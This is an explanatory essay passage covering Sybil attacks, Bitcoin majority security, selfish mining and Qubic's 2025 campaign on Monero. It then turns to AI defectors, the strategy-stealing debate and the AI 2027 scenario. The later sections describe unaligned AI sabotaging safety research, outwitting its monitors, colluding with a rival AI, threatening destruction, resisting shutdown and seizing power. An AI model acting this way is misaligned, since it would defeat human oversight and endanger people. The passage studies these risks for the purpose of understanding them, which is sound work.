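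### One participant, many identities

On an open network, a machine knows the others only by their identities, such as account names or cryptographic keys, and anyone can create more of those. Forging extra identities is called a Sybil attack, which Douceur analyzed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Suppose 99 honest machines share a network with one attacker. If the attacker presents 49 identities, the network appears to have 148 members, exactly enough to tolerate 49 traitors. With 50 identities the attacker can break the agreement, and with 100 it appears to be the majority. Signatures don't help, because they link each message to a key without showing whether different keys have different owners.

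The obvious defense is to require work for each identity, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved that this limits the number of fake identities but doesn't prevent them. An attacker with 50 times the resources of the weakest machine that the network wants to admit can solve 50 puzzles and present 50 identities. The network must also test all identities at the same time. Otherwise, an attacker can use the same computer to pass one test after another and present any number of identities.

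Letting members vouch for newcomers is even riskier. If a newcomer needs, say, five recommendations, an attacker with five identities can use them to admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that a large network needs a trusted authority to certify identities, unless its members have nearly equal resources and test one another in a coordinated way. He considered those conditions unrealistic even for ordinary computers.

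The boycott at the center of the majority argument has a problem if agents can create new identities at will. A defector that nobody will deal with can return under a new name. If agents judge one another by reputation, it can also create identities that vouch for it. An authority that certifies who stands behind each agent would prevent this, but one attraction of the majority argument was that the boycott would work without such an authority.

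### Votes that cost computing power

Bitcoin allocates votes by computing power rather than by counting participants. Its inventor, Nakamoto, pointed out in *Bitcoin* that anyone able to obtain many internet addresses could subvert a system of one vote per address, and proposed "one-CPU-one-vote" instead. Under this rule, someone with 1,000 processors gets 1,000 votes.

Bitcoin's blockchain is a ledger made of blocks, each of which lists transactions and refers to the block before it. To add a block, a participant must find a number that makes the block's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, start with enough zeros. The only known method is trial and error, but anyone can check the answer with a single calculation. Participants who do this work, called miners, earn new coins for each block they add. A miner with 10% of the computing power finds about 10% of the blocks, however many names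 it uses. In the contest formula, each block is a contest with a decisiveness of 1.

When two versions of the chain exist, miners extend the longer one, which normally represents more work. This rule lets honest miners combine their computing power without recognizing or even talking to one another, because their work all lengthens the same chain. An attacker who wants to take back a payment has to build an alternative chain that starts before the payment and outgrows the one the honest miners are extending together.

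Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power and p = 1 − q the share of everyone else. Suppose the attacker is one block behind, and call its chance of ever catching up r. With probability q, it finds the next block and has caught up. Otherwise it is two blocks behind and must close a one-block gap twice, which has probability r². Therefore

r = q + p r²

The solutions are r = 1 and r = q/p. When q is below one half, r = q/p is the correct one, and an attacker z blocks behind must close z one-block gaps, so its chance of catching up is (q/p)^z. When q is one half or more, an attacker that can keep going indefinitely is certain to catch up.

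In practice, the attacker starts mining in secret as soon as it has sent the payment, while the seller waits for blocks to accumulate. Nakamoto therefore also calculated the chance of success with this head start included:

| Attacker's share q | Chance of catching up from 6 blocks behind | Chance if the seller waits for 6 blocks | Blocks to wait for a risk below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0002% | 0.02% | 5 |
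| 30% | 0.6% | 13% | 24 |
| 40% | 9% | 50% | 89 |
| 45% | 30% | 77% | 340 |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | No wait is enough |

Protection weakens long before the attacker reaches a majority. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so if an attacker had 45% of the computing power, a cautious seller would wait more than two days before relying on a payment. The honest side would still have most of the power, but it would need much more time to get safely ahead of the attacker.

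An attacker with a majority still can't create coins from nothing or spend coins that belong to others, because every participant checks each block against the rules and rejects invalid ones. But it can take back its own recent payments and keep other people's transactions out of the ledger.

Some later currencies replaced computing power with stake, so a participant's weight depends on how many coins it holds. Someone who spreads 1,000 coins over 1,000 accounts gains no influence. Both methods make copying pointless, but under both a single rich participant can outweigh thousands of poor ones.

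### Cheating can pay below one half

Nakamoto's calculation assumes that everyone except the attacker follows the protocol. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a large enough minority of miners can earn more than its fair share by breaking the protocol, which people had for years believed was impossible.

In selfish mining, a pool of miners keeps a new block secret and starts on the next one. The other miners keep competing for a place in the chain that the pool has already filled. If the pool finds a second block before the others find one, it has a safe lead. It waits until they have almost caught up and then publishes its longer branch. All miners adopt that branch, as the rules require, and the blocks the others found drop out of the chain and earn nothing.

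The risky moment comes when the pool is only one block ahead and the others find a block. The pool then publishes its own block immediately, and the two compete. Let γ be the fraction of the other miners who build on the pool's block in such a tie. Selfish mining pays if the pool's share of computing power exceeds

(1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

If no other miners build on the pool's block (γ = 0), the threshold is one third. If half of them do, it is one quarter, and if all of them do, it is zero. Both sides waste work, but above the threshold the honest miners waste proportionally more. The network then restores the normal pace of blocks by making its puzzles easier, so each side's reward depends on its share of the blocks that survive. With 40% of the power and γ = 0, a selfish pool ends up with about 48% of the blocks. With 30%, it gets only 27% and would earn more by following the rules.

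Above the threshold, each member of the pool also earns more as the pool grows, so Eyal and Sirer expected miners who care only about income to join until the pool had a majority. The majority argument relies on cooperation becoming more rewarding as it becomes more common, but here defection becomes more rewarding as it spreads, starting from a share well below half.

False identities can still help a pool, even though they carry no votes. A pool can fill the network with nodes that do no mining but pass on its blocks quickly and ignore competing ones. More miners then receive the pool's block first, so γ rises and the threshold falls. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose at random between branches of equal length, which would hold γ at one half. That would protect the network only against pools with less than a quarter of the mining power, and they noted that larger pools already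 existed.

### Qubic's campaign against Monero

Researchers had studied selfish mining for more than a decade, mostly in theory. In August 2025, a blockchain project named Qubic directed its miners at Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Qubic described the campaign as a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. It reported selling the Monero it earned to buy back and destroy its own tokens and to pay its miners bonuses. This gave miners a reason to join even if selfish mining wasn't profitable. According to DL News, Qubic wanted its own miners to eventually provide Monero's security.

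Monero's blocks don't show who mined them. *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) estimates Qubic's share from block data, the instructions Qubic sent to its miners, records that Monero users had collected, and keys that Qubic later disclosed. It attributes 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (23.4%) to Qubic. In the ten periods that looked most like selfish mining, Qubic's share averaged 28.3%. Its share approached or briefly exceeded 50% in a few single hours, but never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

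Monero's supporters argued at the time that Qubic never exceeded 35%, according to BeInCrypto's *Kraken Halts Monero Deposits After Qubic's Disputed 51% Attack Claim* (2025). That was slightly too low, since Lee and Kim estimate 38% for one of the ten periods, but it was much closer than Qubic's claim.

The campaign also earned less than honest mining would have. Over the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4.0% fewer than expected from its computing power. The results fit Eyal and Sirer's theory fairly well. Qubic's blocks tended to reach other miners late, so γ was close to zero and the threshold was about one third. In all five periods when Qubic had less than one third of the computing power, its share of the chain was smaller than its share of computing power. In the five periods when it had more than one third, it came out ahead twice, broke even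 once and fell short twice. The periods were short, so luck may explain some of the differences.

Qubic also had trouble with execution. About 9% of the Qubic blocks that Lee and Kim identified dropped out of the chain, compared with 4% of other miners' blocks, although they may have missed some that other miners lost. At eleven points in the chain, Qubic mined two blocks that competed with each other, and Lee and Kim suspect that its coordination had failed.

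A minority can do damage even while losing money. In a reorganization, a longer branch replaces recent blocks, and payments in the discarded blocks may disappear. Reorganizations on Monero normally replace a single block, but during the campaign they often went deeper. After a six-block reorganization in August, several exchanges stopped Monero withdrawals. One of them, WhiteBIT, told The Defiant that it had paused as a precaution and distinguished the event from a 51% attack. Kraken, a larger exchange, stopped deposits because of concerns that one pool held more than half of the computing power. Later measurements found no lasting majority, so some of the disruption came from the claim that the pool had one.

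An 18-block reorganization of Monero followed on September 14, invalidating about 117 transactions. Monero sellers usually wait for ten blocks, but that did not protect all the affected payments, according to Crypto News Australia's *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns*. Many people suspected Qubic, but its founder denied involvement and the cause was unclear, according to bitbank's Japanese report *Monero上で18ブロックの再編成が発生 約117件の取引が無効化*.

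The Monero community kept mining, and volunteers also connected to Qubic's network, reconstructed its secret blocks and tried to publish them early, which would have spoiled the strategy. Qubic encrypted its messages, then withheld parts of its blocks until it was ready to release them. Lee and Kim could not establish whether the volunteers had reduced Qubic's earnings.

Kraken later resumed deposits under stricter requirements, according to FinanceFeeds' *Monero Network Shaken by 51% Attack Claims*. Monero researchers also discussed checkpoints, a system in which trusted servers would designate blocks as settled for the whole network. ForkLog reported that one researcher, known as Rucknium, thought Monero would have to give up some decentralization to counter Qubic. Checkpoints would bring back the trusted authority that Douceur had considered necessary, and their protection would not depend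 on who had the most computing power.

Between the start of August and October 17, Monero's price fell 1%, while the price of Qubic's token fell 43%. This suggests that the attack failed to destroy confidence in Monero, but it doesn't show what the campaign was worth to Qubic, which may have valued the publicity.

### How many copies make one defector?

Copying an AI agent means copying a file, but each copy needs chips and electricity to run. Blockchain miners are similarly limited, because they can create new identities easily but need computing power to mine. Computing power therefore limits how many copies of an agent can be active at once, though the limit may be very high, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it.

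Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report estimates the computing power that human-level AI would require. If such an AI arrived around 2036, her estimates imply that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10% of the number of working-age people in the world. The copies could then earn money and rent more hardware. The estimate is rough, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would still be tens of millions of copies.

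At first, these copies would belong to whoever controlled the hardware. To get hundreds of millions of copies, a defecting agent has to persuade someone to run them, or rent or steal the computing power. Owners of cooperative agents can make copies too, so copying favors whichever side controls more computing power.

The frequency of defectors can therefore change a great deal while their share of resources stays the same. Suppose 900 cooperative agents use one unit of computing power each, and a defector controls 1,000 units. If the defector runs as one very large agent, defectors are about 0.1% of the population. If it runs as 1,000 copies, they are about 53%. It controls about 53% of the computing power in both cases. The large agent may be more or less capable than the 1,000 copies together, but one can't tell which by counting agents.

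How to count copies depends on what they are doing. In a market where each agent deals with others separately, 1,000 selfish copies can all trade with one another, so each one matters to a boycott. If they all take orders from one coordinator, as machines in a mining pool do, they count as a single participant in bargaining or planning an attack. Qubic's competing blocks show that this coordination can fail.

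Independence matters most when agents are supposed to check one another. Suppose 100 agents must jointly approve a payment, using a procedure that tolerates 33 faulty members, and each agent has a 1% chance of being faulty. If their faults are independent, the chance that 34 or more are faulty is practically zero. If 40 of them are copies of one model and share its flaws, that chance is at least 1%, because a single flaw can make all 40 fail together. Douceur originally raised a similar concern, that a user who asks several machines to repeat a task as a safeguard may unknowingly be asking the same machine each time.

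### What a ledger has and AI agents lack

Weighting votes by resources works for a blockchain because its participants agree on what to measure. Bitcoin measures the computing power used on one particular puzzle, and the length of each side's chain shows how much that side has used. AI agents have no common unit. An agent might have little computing power but hold the password to a power grid, or have plenty of money but no access to anything important. Nobody has a formula for adding these up, so even a well-informed observer might not know which side has the majority.

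The rules of a ledger are also fixed, and any participant can easily check whether a block is valid. It is much harder to determine whether an agent has respected human interests, and two honest observers may disagree. Cooperative agents may therefore fail to recognize a defector, or mistake one another for defectors. They also lack an equivalent of the longest-chain rule, which automatically combines participants' separate efforts into a joint defense.

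Finally, a blockchain's rules limit what an attacker with most of the mining power can take. An attacker with 60% of Bitcoin's mining power still can't spend other people's coins, because everyone else's software would reject the transaction. A group of AI agents with 60% of the world's computing power would face no such limit unless someone had built one into the systems it could reach. Users affected by the disruption on Monero could resend their payments, and exchanges could suspend service until it ended. The harm from an attack on a water supply would be harder to repair.

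## The strategy-stealing argument: does a majority of resources suffice?

A defector gains no computing power by running as a thousand agents, so counting resources avoids the problem of fake majorities. But would people be safe if they and the AI agents on their side held most of the resources? Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gave the best-known argument that they would. Christiano, an alignment researcher, contrasts aligned AI, which tries to do what its users want, with unaligned AI, which pursues goals of its own and so plays the part of the defector. His argument has four steps:

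1. Unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources. People control the other 99% and have aligned AI to help them.
2. Divide the 99% into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI.
3. For any strategy the unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, each group has a strategy that would gain it about as much influence.
4. That leaves 100 equal competitors. Each can expect about 1% of the eventual influence, so people can expect 99% between them.

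Christiano called step 3 the strategy-stealing assumption. It refers to flexible influence, which people can decide later how to use. They need this flexibility because they don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips (the field's standard example of a pointless goal) already does. But even that AI needs money and energy before it can make many paperclips. An aligned AI could gather them in exactly the same way and put the money in a different bank account.

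Game theorists use "strategy stealing" for a proof about games like tic-tac-toe, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if going second. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy. "Stealing" in this sense doesn't require watching an opponent and copying its moves.

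Christiano's argument uses share of resources in place of frequency, so the 99% could belong to ten large agents or ten billion small ones. How common a set of values is still matters for strategies that work by helping like-minded agents, such as trading with them first. These strategies work better the more resources those agents hold, so a majority can copy them from a minority, but not the reverse. The boycott in the majority argument is one such strategy.

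Christiano did not claim to have proved the assumption. He considered it a plausible default and looked for ways it could fail.

### Taylor's coalition result

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player chooses an action, and the players then receive shares that are never negative and add up to 1. The shares may depend on some fact about the world that nobody knows. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions also swaps their shares, so no player has a built-in advantage.

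Taylor proved that for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k. Suppose 10 of 100 players form a minority coalition, so k = 10. The other 90 divide into nine teams of ten, and each team independently uses the minority's strategy, making any random choices separately. All ten teams are interchangeable, so each expects a tenth of the total, and the majority expects nine tenths. This holds whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, so the majority doesn't have to understand the world better than the minority does.

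The majority also needs very little unity. The members of each team must coordinate as well as the minority does, but the nine teams don't need a common plan. Under the contest formula, a defector of strength 2 would usually beat 99 separate agents of strength 1 if the contest is very decisive. If 98 of those agents pair up, the defector faces 49 teams as strong as itself. Its chance of winning is then about 2%, which is also its share of the total strength, however decisive the contest is.

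The argument assumes that two agents of strength 1 can act as one agent of strength 2. That is reasonable for money and computing power but less so for capability, since two average programmers may never find a flaw that one brilliant programmer would. Step 3 therefore requires aligned AI to be about as capable as unaligned AI with the same resources.

The theorem guarantees less to a narrow majority. With 60% of the players, the guarantee is only half of the total, and in some games the majority can't get more. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less common color split the prize. If two allies choose different colors, the winning color will include one of them and at most one of the other three players. The allies therefore get at least half, which leaves the majority of three with at most half. In other symmetric games, a majority of any size can take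 almost everything. If each player names a number from 1 to 100 and the prize goes to those who named the most common one, a majority can secretly agree on a random number. The outsiders then expect less than 1% in total.

Taylor noted that the majority must know something about the minority's strategy to copy it, and that good strategies in the real world depend on an agent's circumstances, such as its location. If an unaligned AI's 1% of the world's resources is access to a power grid, a group whose 1% is money can't do the same things. The other 99% may not divide into 99 sets like the AI's.

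### When the same resources achieve less

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could fail and considered a failure of alignment the most important. If every highly capable AI inevitably wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips and useless to everyone else. The 99 groups would have the same resources as the unaligned AI but no equally good way to use them, so step 3 would fail.

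A failure of alignment would also undermine step 1. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Christiano's essay, thought that people would probably keep their 99% if they had solved alignment and weren't fighting one another. He was less sure how they would get into that position. He usually worried about scenarios in which people deploy AI without having solved alignment, and in those he expected unaligned AI to end up with most of the resources. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* argues that because people start with all the power, they can lose it only if they first give some of it up irreversibly, which would be a mistake if they wanted to keep it. Deploying an AI that they wrongly believed to be aligned would be such a mistake.

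Alignment might also succeed but make AI slower or more expensive. Even a small disadvantage adds up if it recurs every year. Suppose unaligned AI starts with 1% of all resources, and its resources grow each year by a factor somewhat larger than everyone else's:

| How much larger its yearly growth factor is | Years until it holds half of all resources |
|---|---|
| 1% | 462 |
| 5% | 94 |
| 10% | 48 |
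| 50% | 11 |

If the defecting AI had a 1% growth advantage, people would have centuries to restrain it or improve their own AI. With a 50% advantage, a 99% majority would last about a decade. Chassang's cooperative farmers, who grow more slowly because they send beer to people, face the same problem.

Some human values may also be harder to serve than simple goals. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Lukas Finnveden pointed out that AI systems and institutions are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and that simple goals are easier to coordinate around. A company, for example, can measure clicks far more easily than whether its users are better off. Influence could then shift toward groups that pursue measurable goals, even if no rogue AI took any of it.

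Christiano was less worried about institutions than about AI. A company with 10,000 employees may be smarter than any of them, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends to people. Since 2025, people have debated whether this will last. The fear, known as gradual disempowerment, is that people will lose influence to companies and governments that run on AI, even if no AI seizes power.

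One argument in that debate compares two rival organizations whose AI does what they ask. The first asks its AI for as much power as possible, while the second asks for the same but insists that people stay in charge. The first is likely to win, and its own people may no longer be in charge when it does. A common reply is that people can let AI make the decisions without letting it keep the profits, and that shareholders have a strong incentive to protect their claim to those profits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the argument for economic disempowerment unconvincing as stated, but takes seriously the possibility that AI might be partly misaligned without seeking power. Much depends on whether people can remain the owners without slowing their growth, because if their growth is slower every year, even a 99% share will eventually shrink.

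### Human weaknesses

Even if aligned and unaligned AI were equally capable, only aligned AI would have people to protect. People need food, a livable environment and time to work out what they want. An AI that needs none of these could threaten them with an engineered plague, but they could not threaten it with one. Christiano noted that people might also have an advantage, because AI depends on complex infrastructure.

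Persuasion also weakens the argument, because if an aligned AI does whatever its users want, an opponent can redirect it by changing what they want. People would still control 99% of the resources but would use them for the opponent's ends. Values can also drift without manipulation. A sixteenth-century nobleman with very specific wishes for the distant future had no reliable way to make later generations share them. Christiano called this drift the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing had failed in the past. He worried about it much less than about AI, partly because he was willing to let future generations decide for themselves.

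People also want to use resources now. Suppose they spend nine tenths of their 99 units on present needs and invest the other 9.9. If the AI invests its 1 unit, it can expect about 9% of the long-run influence instead of 1%. Christiano described this as a one-time advantage that would not change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on the essay, replied that people could lose much of the future's value even from a one-time advantage, if on reflection they would have given the long term more weight. And if people spend part of their income every year, their resources will grow more slowly than the AI's every year, so the advantage will not be one-time.

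In reply to Dai, Christiano said that his list of possible failures should probably also include people handing resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

### Threats and destruction

In Taylor's theorem, the shares add up to 1 whatever the players do. In reality, players can destroy what they are competing for, and Finnveden noted that they can use the threat of destruction in bargaining. Suppose the unaligned AI holds one unit of resources, people hold the other 99, and each side has a weapon that would destroy all 100. The AI threatens to use its weapon unless people give it 30 units. People keep 69 units if they give in and none if the AI carries out its threat. They can make the same threat, but they would risk 99 units to gain at most one, while the AI risks one to gain 30.

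People might still refuse. The AI would lose its own unit by carrying out the threat, and it gains nothing by threatening people who never give in. But the two sides can no longer expect the same strategy to work equally well for both.

Some agents might even welcome the destruction. Dai pointed out that someone might build an AI to kill everyone in order to end suffering, and Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage.

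Destruction can also be a side effect of groups saving resources. Spending on catastrophe prevention benefits every group, so a small group can leave it to others and invest what it saves. If the 99 groups copied this strategy, people would keep their 99% share, but catastrophe would become more likely for everyone.

### Can an AI defer to people and still compete?

Dai's main objection was that deferring to people may itself make AI less competitive. People make mistakes about what will help them in the long run, and an AI that defers to them has to respect those mistakes, while an unaligned AI does not. Some of the best strategies may also be too subtle for people to understand. In Dai's chess example, someone playing against a superhuman program may know that it is getting into better positions, but can do nothing about it except let another program make all the moves.

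Christiano replied that people would give their AI a general goal, such as making money and keeping them in control of it, or acquiring flexible influence that they could use later. They would not give it detailed instructions, such as starting a car company because they had heard that car companies were profitable. The AI would look for a strategy using everything an unaligned AI would know about which resources are useful. Even if it understood nothing about its users, Christiano argued, it should do no worse than an AI looking for resources that serve many different goals.

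Dai suspected that Christiano was relying on two different ideas of what people want. An AI that does only what they specifically ask for is easier to keep safe, while one that does whatever will give them influence can compete. Christiano explained that he meant what people would want on reflection, which may differ from what they say when asked. Dai then pointed out that an AI might conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its users would on reflection want it to keep running, and so resist their attempts to shut it down. Christiano answered that it might be wise to make AI always accept correction, even if its users would on reflection prefer otherwise.

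An AI with that safeguard always accepts correction, so it will sometimes abandon a better plan because its users are wrong. An unaligned AI never has to do this. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often people intervene and how often they are mistaken. It might be small if they could approve general goals and rarely had to overrule particular decisions. It would be much larger if they had to check every important decision while competing with a faster opponent.

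### A hidden defector that strikes first

Critics also object that a defector might never compete openly. A group with a quarter of one percent of the world's resources could secretly prepare an attack that kills or disables everyone else, and once the attack began, it would be too late to copy the strategy. Defenders of the assumption reply that it means only that people have an equally good strategy available, not that they can wait for the attack and then copy it.

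The reply is right about what the assumption means, but the equally good strategy might be to strike first. If all 100 groups were equally willing and able to strike first, and the winner took everything, each would have a 1% chance of winning. People's expected share would still be 99%, but they would have a 1% chance of losing everything. Taylor's theorem doesn't rule out this risk, because it concerns only the average outcome.

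If only the unaligned AI is willing to strike, its chance of taking everything is the chance that its attack succeeds, and its share of resources matters only as far as it affects that chance. The cooperative majority can't copy this strategy by planning surprise attacks of its own without giving up the norm that made it cooperative. It also may not know whom to attack. The majority could defend itself instead, but the resources it would need depend on the offense-defense balance, and a 99% share may or may not be enough.

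### Carlsmith's case against the assumption

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, argued that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, even if people solve the technical problem of alignment. People with good values may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, while a competitor uses whatever works. The most effective strategy might also involve widespread suffering or tyranny, and people who care about preventing these could not adopt it without defeating their own purpose. Carlsmith considered the success of liberal societies over the past century only weak evidence that good values are competitive, because that period covers very few of the possible ways to organize a society.

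He worried most about a failure involving what he called locusts, agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1% faster. People would not want to do this because they have better uses for a galaxy, and even an AI that wants paperclips would rather turn it into paperclips, but locusts would burn it. If such waste brings an advantage, people can match the locusts only by destroying the resources they were competing for.

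Carlsmith distinguished this from an ordinary arms race. Two countries that both want to spend less on weapons can gain from an agreement to do so, if they can trust each other to keep it. People and a paperclip AI could likewise agree not to burn galaxies. Locusts have no reason to agree, because they want to burn galaxies.

In a reply to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter estimated a perhaps 80% chance that defenders have the advantage in space. If they do, people could keep whatever they reached first, so ignoring locusts entirely might lose only about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter thought other failures could be serious, including a race to launch space probes, which would put anyone who stopped to reflect at a disadvantage, and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. An agent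 with very few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay. Against such an agent, the size of the majority would matter less than whether it was monitoring everywhere.

Readers of Christiano's essay were also skeptical. In a poll attached to it, 23 of them estimated the probability that the assumption is accurate enough to act on. The median was 28%, and only four gave a figure above 50%. The sample is small and self-selected, and the answers don't show which possible failures worried them.

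Carlsmith's remedy is to limit competition. A majority could forbid anyone to create locusts, or stop them before they grew too strong. It might also have to restrict reproduction, military power or the settlement of space. He thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of such restriction, but he finds the prospect frightening because an authority able to enforce it could also become tyrannical or halt progress. The majority would have to act while it still had the resources to enforce its rules.

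## The AI 2027 scenario and whether a small lead can become decisive

A majority can restrain a faster-growing rival only while it has more resources than the rival. With the growth advantages considered so far, that would last about a decade or more. Some forecasters think the majority could have much less time, because an AI that is good at AI research can help build a better one. A lead of a few months might then keep widening until nobody else could compete.

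In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages that would let an actor achieve "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) adopts this definition. Bostrom uses the term singleton for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. An actor could have a decisive strategic advantage without using it, and countries could create a singleton by agreement, for example by founding a world government.

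### How the leading system pulls ahead

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known story of AI gaining such an advantage, *AI 2027*, as a month-by-month forecast. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, although their median estimates were somewhat later. In July 2025, they added a year and a half to one of their main estimates, the median date for an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. The mechanism they describe doesn't depend on the exact dates.

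The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its best AI for AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the speedup with a progress multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress the company makes in one week with AI's help. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to turn computing power into performance.

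| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4. Each is a better AI researcher than any person and thinks about 50 times as fast. This workforce raises the multiplier on the speed of AI research only to 50, because experiments still need computing power.

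OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's AI computing power at this point, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10%. DeepCent stays in the race by stealing Agent-2. In August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind and makes ten months' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress each month, while OpenBrain makes about 25.

### Why nobody stops it

Agent-4 is a defector. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks but could check its honesty only in a narrow range of cases. As a result, its goals are to grow and do research, with almost no concern for people. The closest thing to a cooperative majority is an army of Agent-3 copies that monitor its work. They detect signs of a problem. For example, Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been sabotaging the work. But Agent-4 is far more capable than its monitors, and it runs the company's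 cybersecurity.

A committee of company and government officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and DeepCent could take the lead during a pause. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 gains power mainly by giving excellent advice and being very good at ordinary lobbying. At the end of 2027, it could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits. By mid-2028, it controls almost all of OpenBrain's computing power. The leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, understands what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. DeepCent-2 is also a defector, with somewhat different goals, and the two agree to support each other against people. In 2029, the US and Chinese governments, believing that a joint successor called Consensus-1 will serve everyone, let it replace the two AIs. Consensus-1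 "has no rival", and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

OpenBrain's AI never gets decisively ahead of DeepCent's in this story. Its lead is two months in August 2027 and three in November, and the rivalry ends in a deal. The decisive gap is between both AIs and the people who let them run research, security and weapons production. No AI of similar capability follows the norm, so there is no cooperative majority among the most capable agents. The small lead over DeepCent still matters because it makes a pause look too dangerous. In an alternative ending that starts from the same decision, people slow down and remain in control.

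### When growth widens a lead

Growth can turn a small share into a large one in two ways. One is the steady growth advantage described earlier, which takes only a few years if it is large enough. Suppose a defector has 1% of all resources and doubles them every four months, while everyone else's resources double every year. The defector's resources grow eightfold each year and the others' twofold, so the ratio between them quadruples:

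| Years | Defector's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 91% |

The defector reaches half after ln 99 / ln 4 ≈ 3.3 years. But it has to keep growing faster the whole time, and the others have three years to copy whatever makes it faster.

The other way is for size itself to speed up growth. Let each agent's resources x grow according to

dx/dt = k x^(1+e)

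where k is the same for everyone. An agent's growth rate in percentage terms is then proportional to x^e:

- If e is below 0, larger agents grow more slowly, and gaps close.
- If e is 0, all agents grow at the same rate, and the ratios between them stay fixed.
- If e is above 0, larger agents grow faster, and the largest one runs away from the rest.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, drew the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Exponential growth, where e is 0, preserves existing ratios of power, while faster-than-exponential growth widens any lead. He considered a sudden leap the worst case, because whoever made it could use it to find all the other improvements first.

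For e = 1, the equation has the solution x(t) = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t), where x₀ is the starting amount. Suppose a defector starts with 1 unit and 198 cooperative agents start with half a unit each, so the defector has 1% of the total. If k is 0.1, the defector initially grows by 10% a year and each of the others by 5%:

| Years | Defector | The other 198 together | Defector's share |
|---|---|---|---|
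| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 5 | 2 | 132 | 1.5% |
| 9 | 10 | 180 | 5% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 196 | 34% |
| 9.99 | 1,000 | 198 | 83% |

The formula gives the defector infinite resources after ten years, though real growth would run into limits before then. Under the formula, the defector looks unimportant for nine years, and its share of resources passes half less than three weeks before the ten-year mark. A majority that watched only resource shares would get very little warning.

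If the 198 agents pool their 99 units of resources and grow as one, they beat the defector. Their growth runs away after about five weeks, when the defector has grown by only 1%. Even three agents pooling their 1.5 units would win, because their growth runs away after 6.7 years, when the defector has only 3 units. Increasing returns therefore favor the largest single pool of resources, and a side with 99% of the resources can lose if its members grow separately.

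A small lead would take much longer to become decisive if e were small. At e = 0.1, an agent twice as large as another grows only 7% faster. AI that speeds up AI research raises e, while shortages of computing power and increasingly hard research problems lower it. Copying also weakens the advantage of size, because smaller agents can benefit from what the leader has learned.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

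Forethought, a research organization, applied this reasoning to countries after AGI. If AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more labor and use that labor to produce more output. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much. If it does, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

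Trade works like the pooling in the example above. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries traded with one another, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world this way. Forethought finds it plausible that the United States could pass that threshold after developing AGI, since a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would give it about 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

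Cutting off trade would reduce output because no country can make everything it needs. In one of Forethought's examples, every country's output temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. But if output then doubled every year or even every few weeks, the leader would soon recover, and it could use the threat of a cutoff to negotiate better terms.

Forethought takes most seriously the objection that technology spreads. The leader has to make discoveries, while others can copy them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built on American training methods for its R1 model. AI companies in the leading country would also compete to sell their services abroad. An American AI might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots, which would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that make its own companies richer.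 Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

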